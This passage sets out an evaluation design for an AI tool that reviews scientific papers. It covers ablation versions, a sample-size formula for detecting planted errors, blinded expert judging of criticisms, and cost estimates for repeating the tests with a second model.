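| A | One detailed prompt, with the rest of the budget spent on repeated reviews or rechecking |
| B | The same prompt plus the new part, with any remaining budget spent as in A |
| C | The full system |
| D | The full system, with general rereading in place of the new part |

Comparing B with A measures the effect of adding the part to the baseline, and comparing D with C measures the effect of removing it from the full design. Comparing C with A tests whether the full design is better than having the baseline do more work. The builder should adjust the prompts for all versions on papers that are not used in the test, with equal effort for each version. Running C twice would show how much its results vary by chance.

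**Sample size.** Suppose each test paper contains one planted error and every version reviews the same papers. For a paired comparison, the number of papers needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × q / d²

Here q is the share of papers on which only one of the two versions finds the error, and d is the smallest difference in recall worth detecting. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If q is 20%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 160 papers, a 5-point difference about 630 and a 4-point difference about 980. A small pilot can estimate q. If a paper contains several errors, the analysis should treat the paper as the unit, because errors in the same paper aren't independent.

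The builder should choose one main measure and one main comparison before seeing the results. For a tool that advises authors, recall of planted errors is a reasonable choice, together with false flags on unaltered copies of the same papers. The results should also include cost, running time, review length and failed runs. If the tool scores or ranks papers, the builder should also compare its output with human scores or decisions.

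Experts should judge individual criticisms from the versions in the main comparison without knowing which version produced them. The criticisms should appear in random order and a common format. If two versions each contribute five criticisms per paper on 40 papers, there are 400 to judge. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took about 9.5 minutes per criticism, a pace at which judging all 400 would take roughly 63 hours. If precision is around 80%, this sample gives a good chance of detecting a difference in precision of about 12 percentage points between the versions, but not a difference of three or four.

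The builder should repeat the test of all four versions with a current model from another company. At ScholarPeer's price of $1.20 per review, running four versions on 160 altered papers and their unaltered copies with two models would cost about $3,100, excluding judges and experts. If that is too expensive, the builder should repeat only C and D. A part that helps only one of the two models may still be worth using with that model, but the builder should run C and D again before switching to that model's successor.
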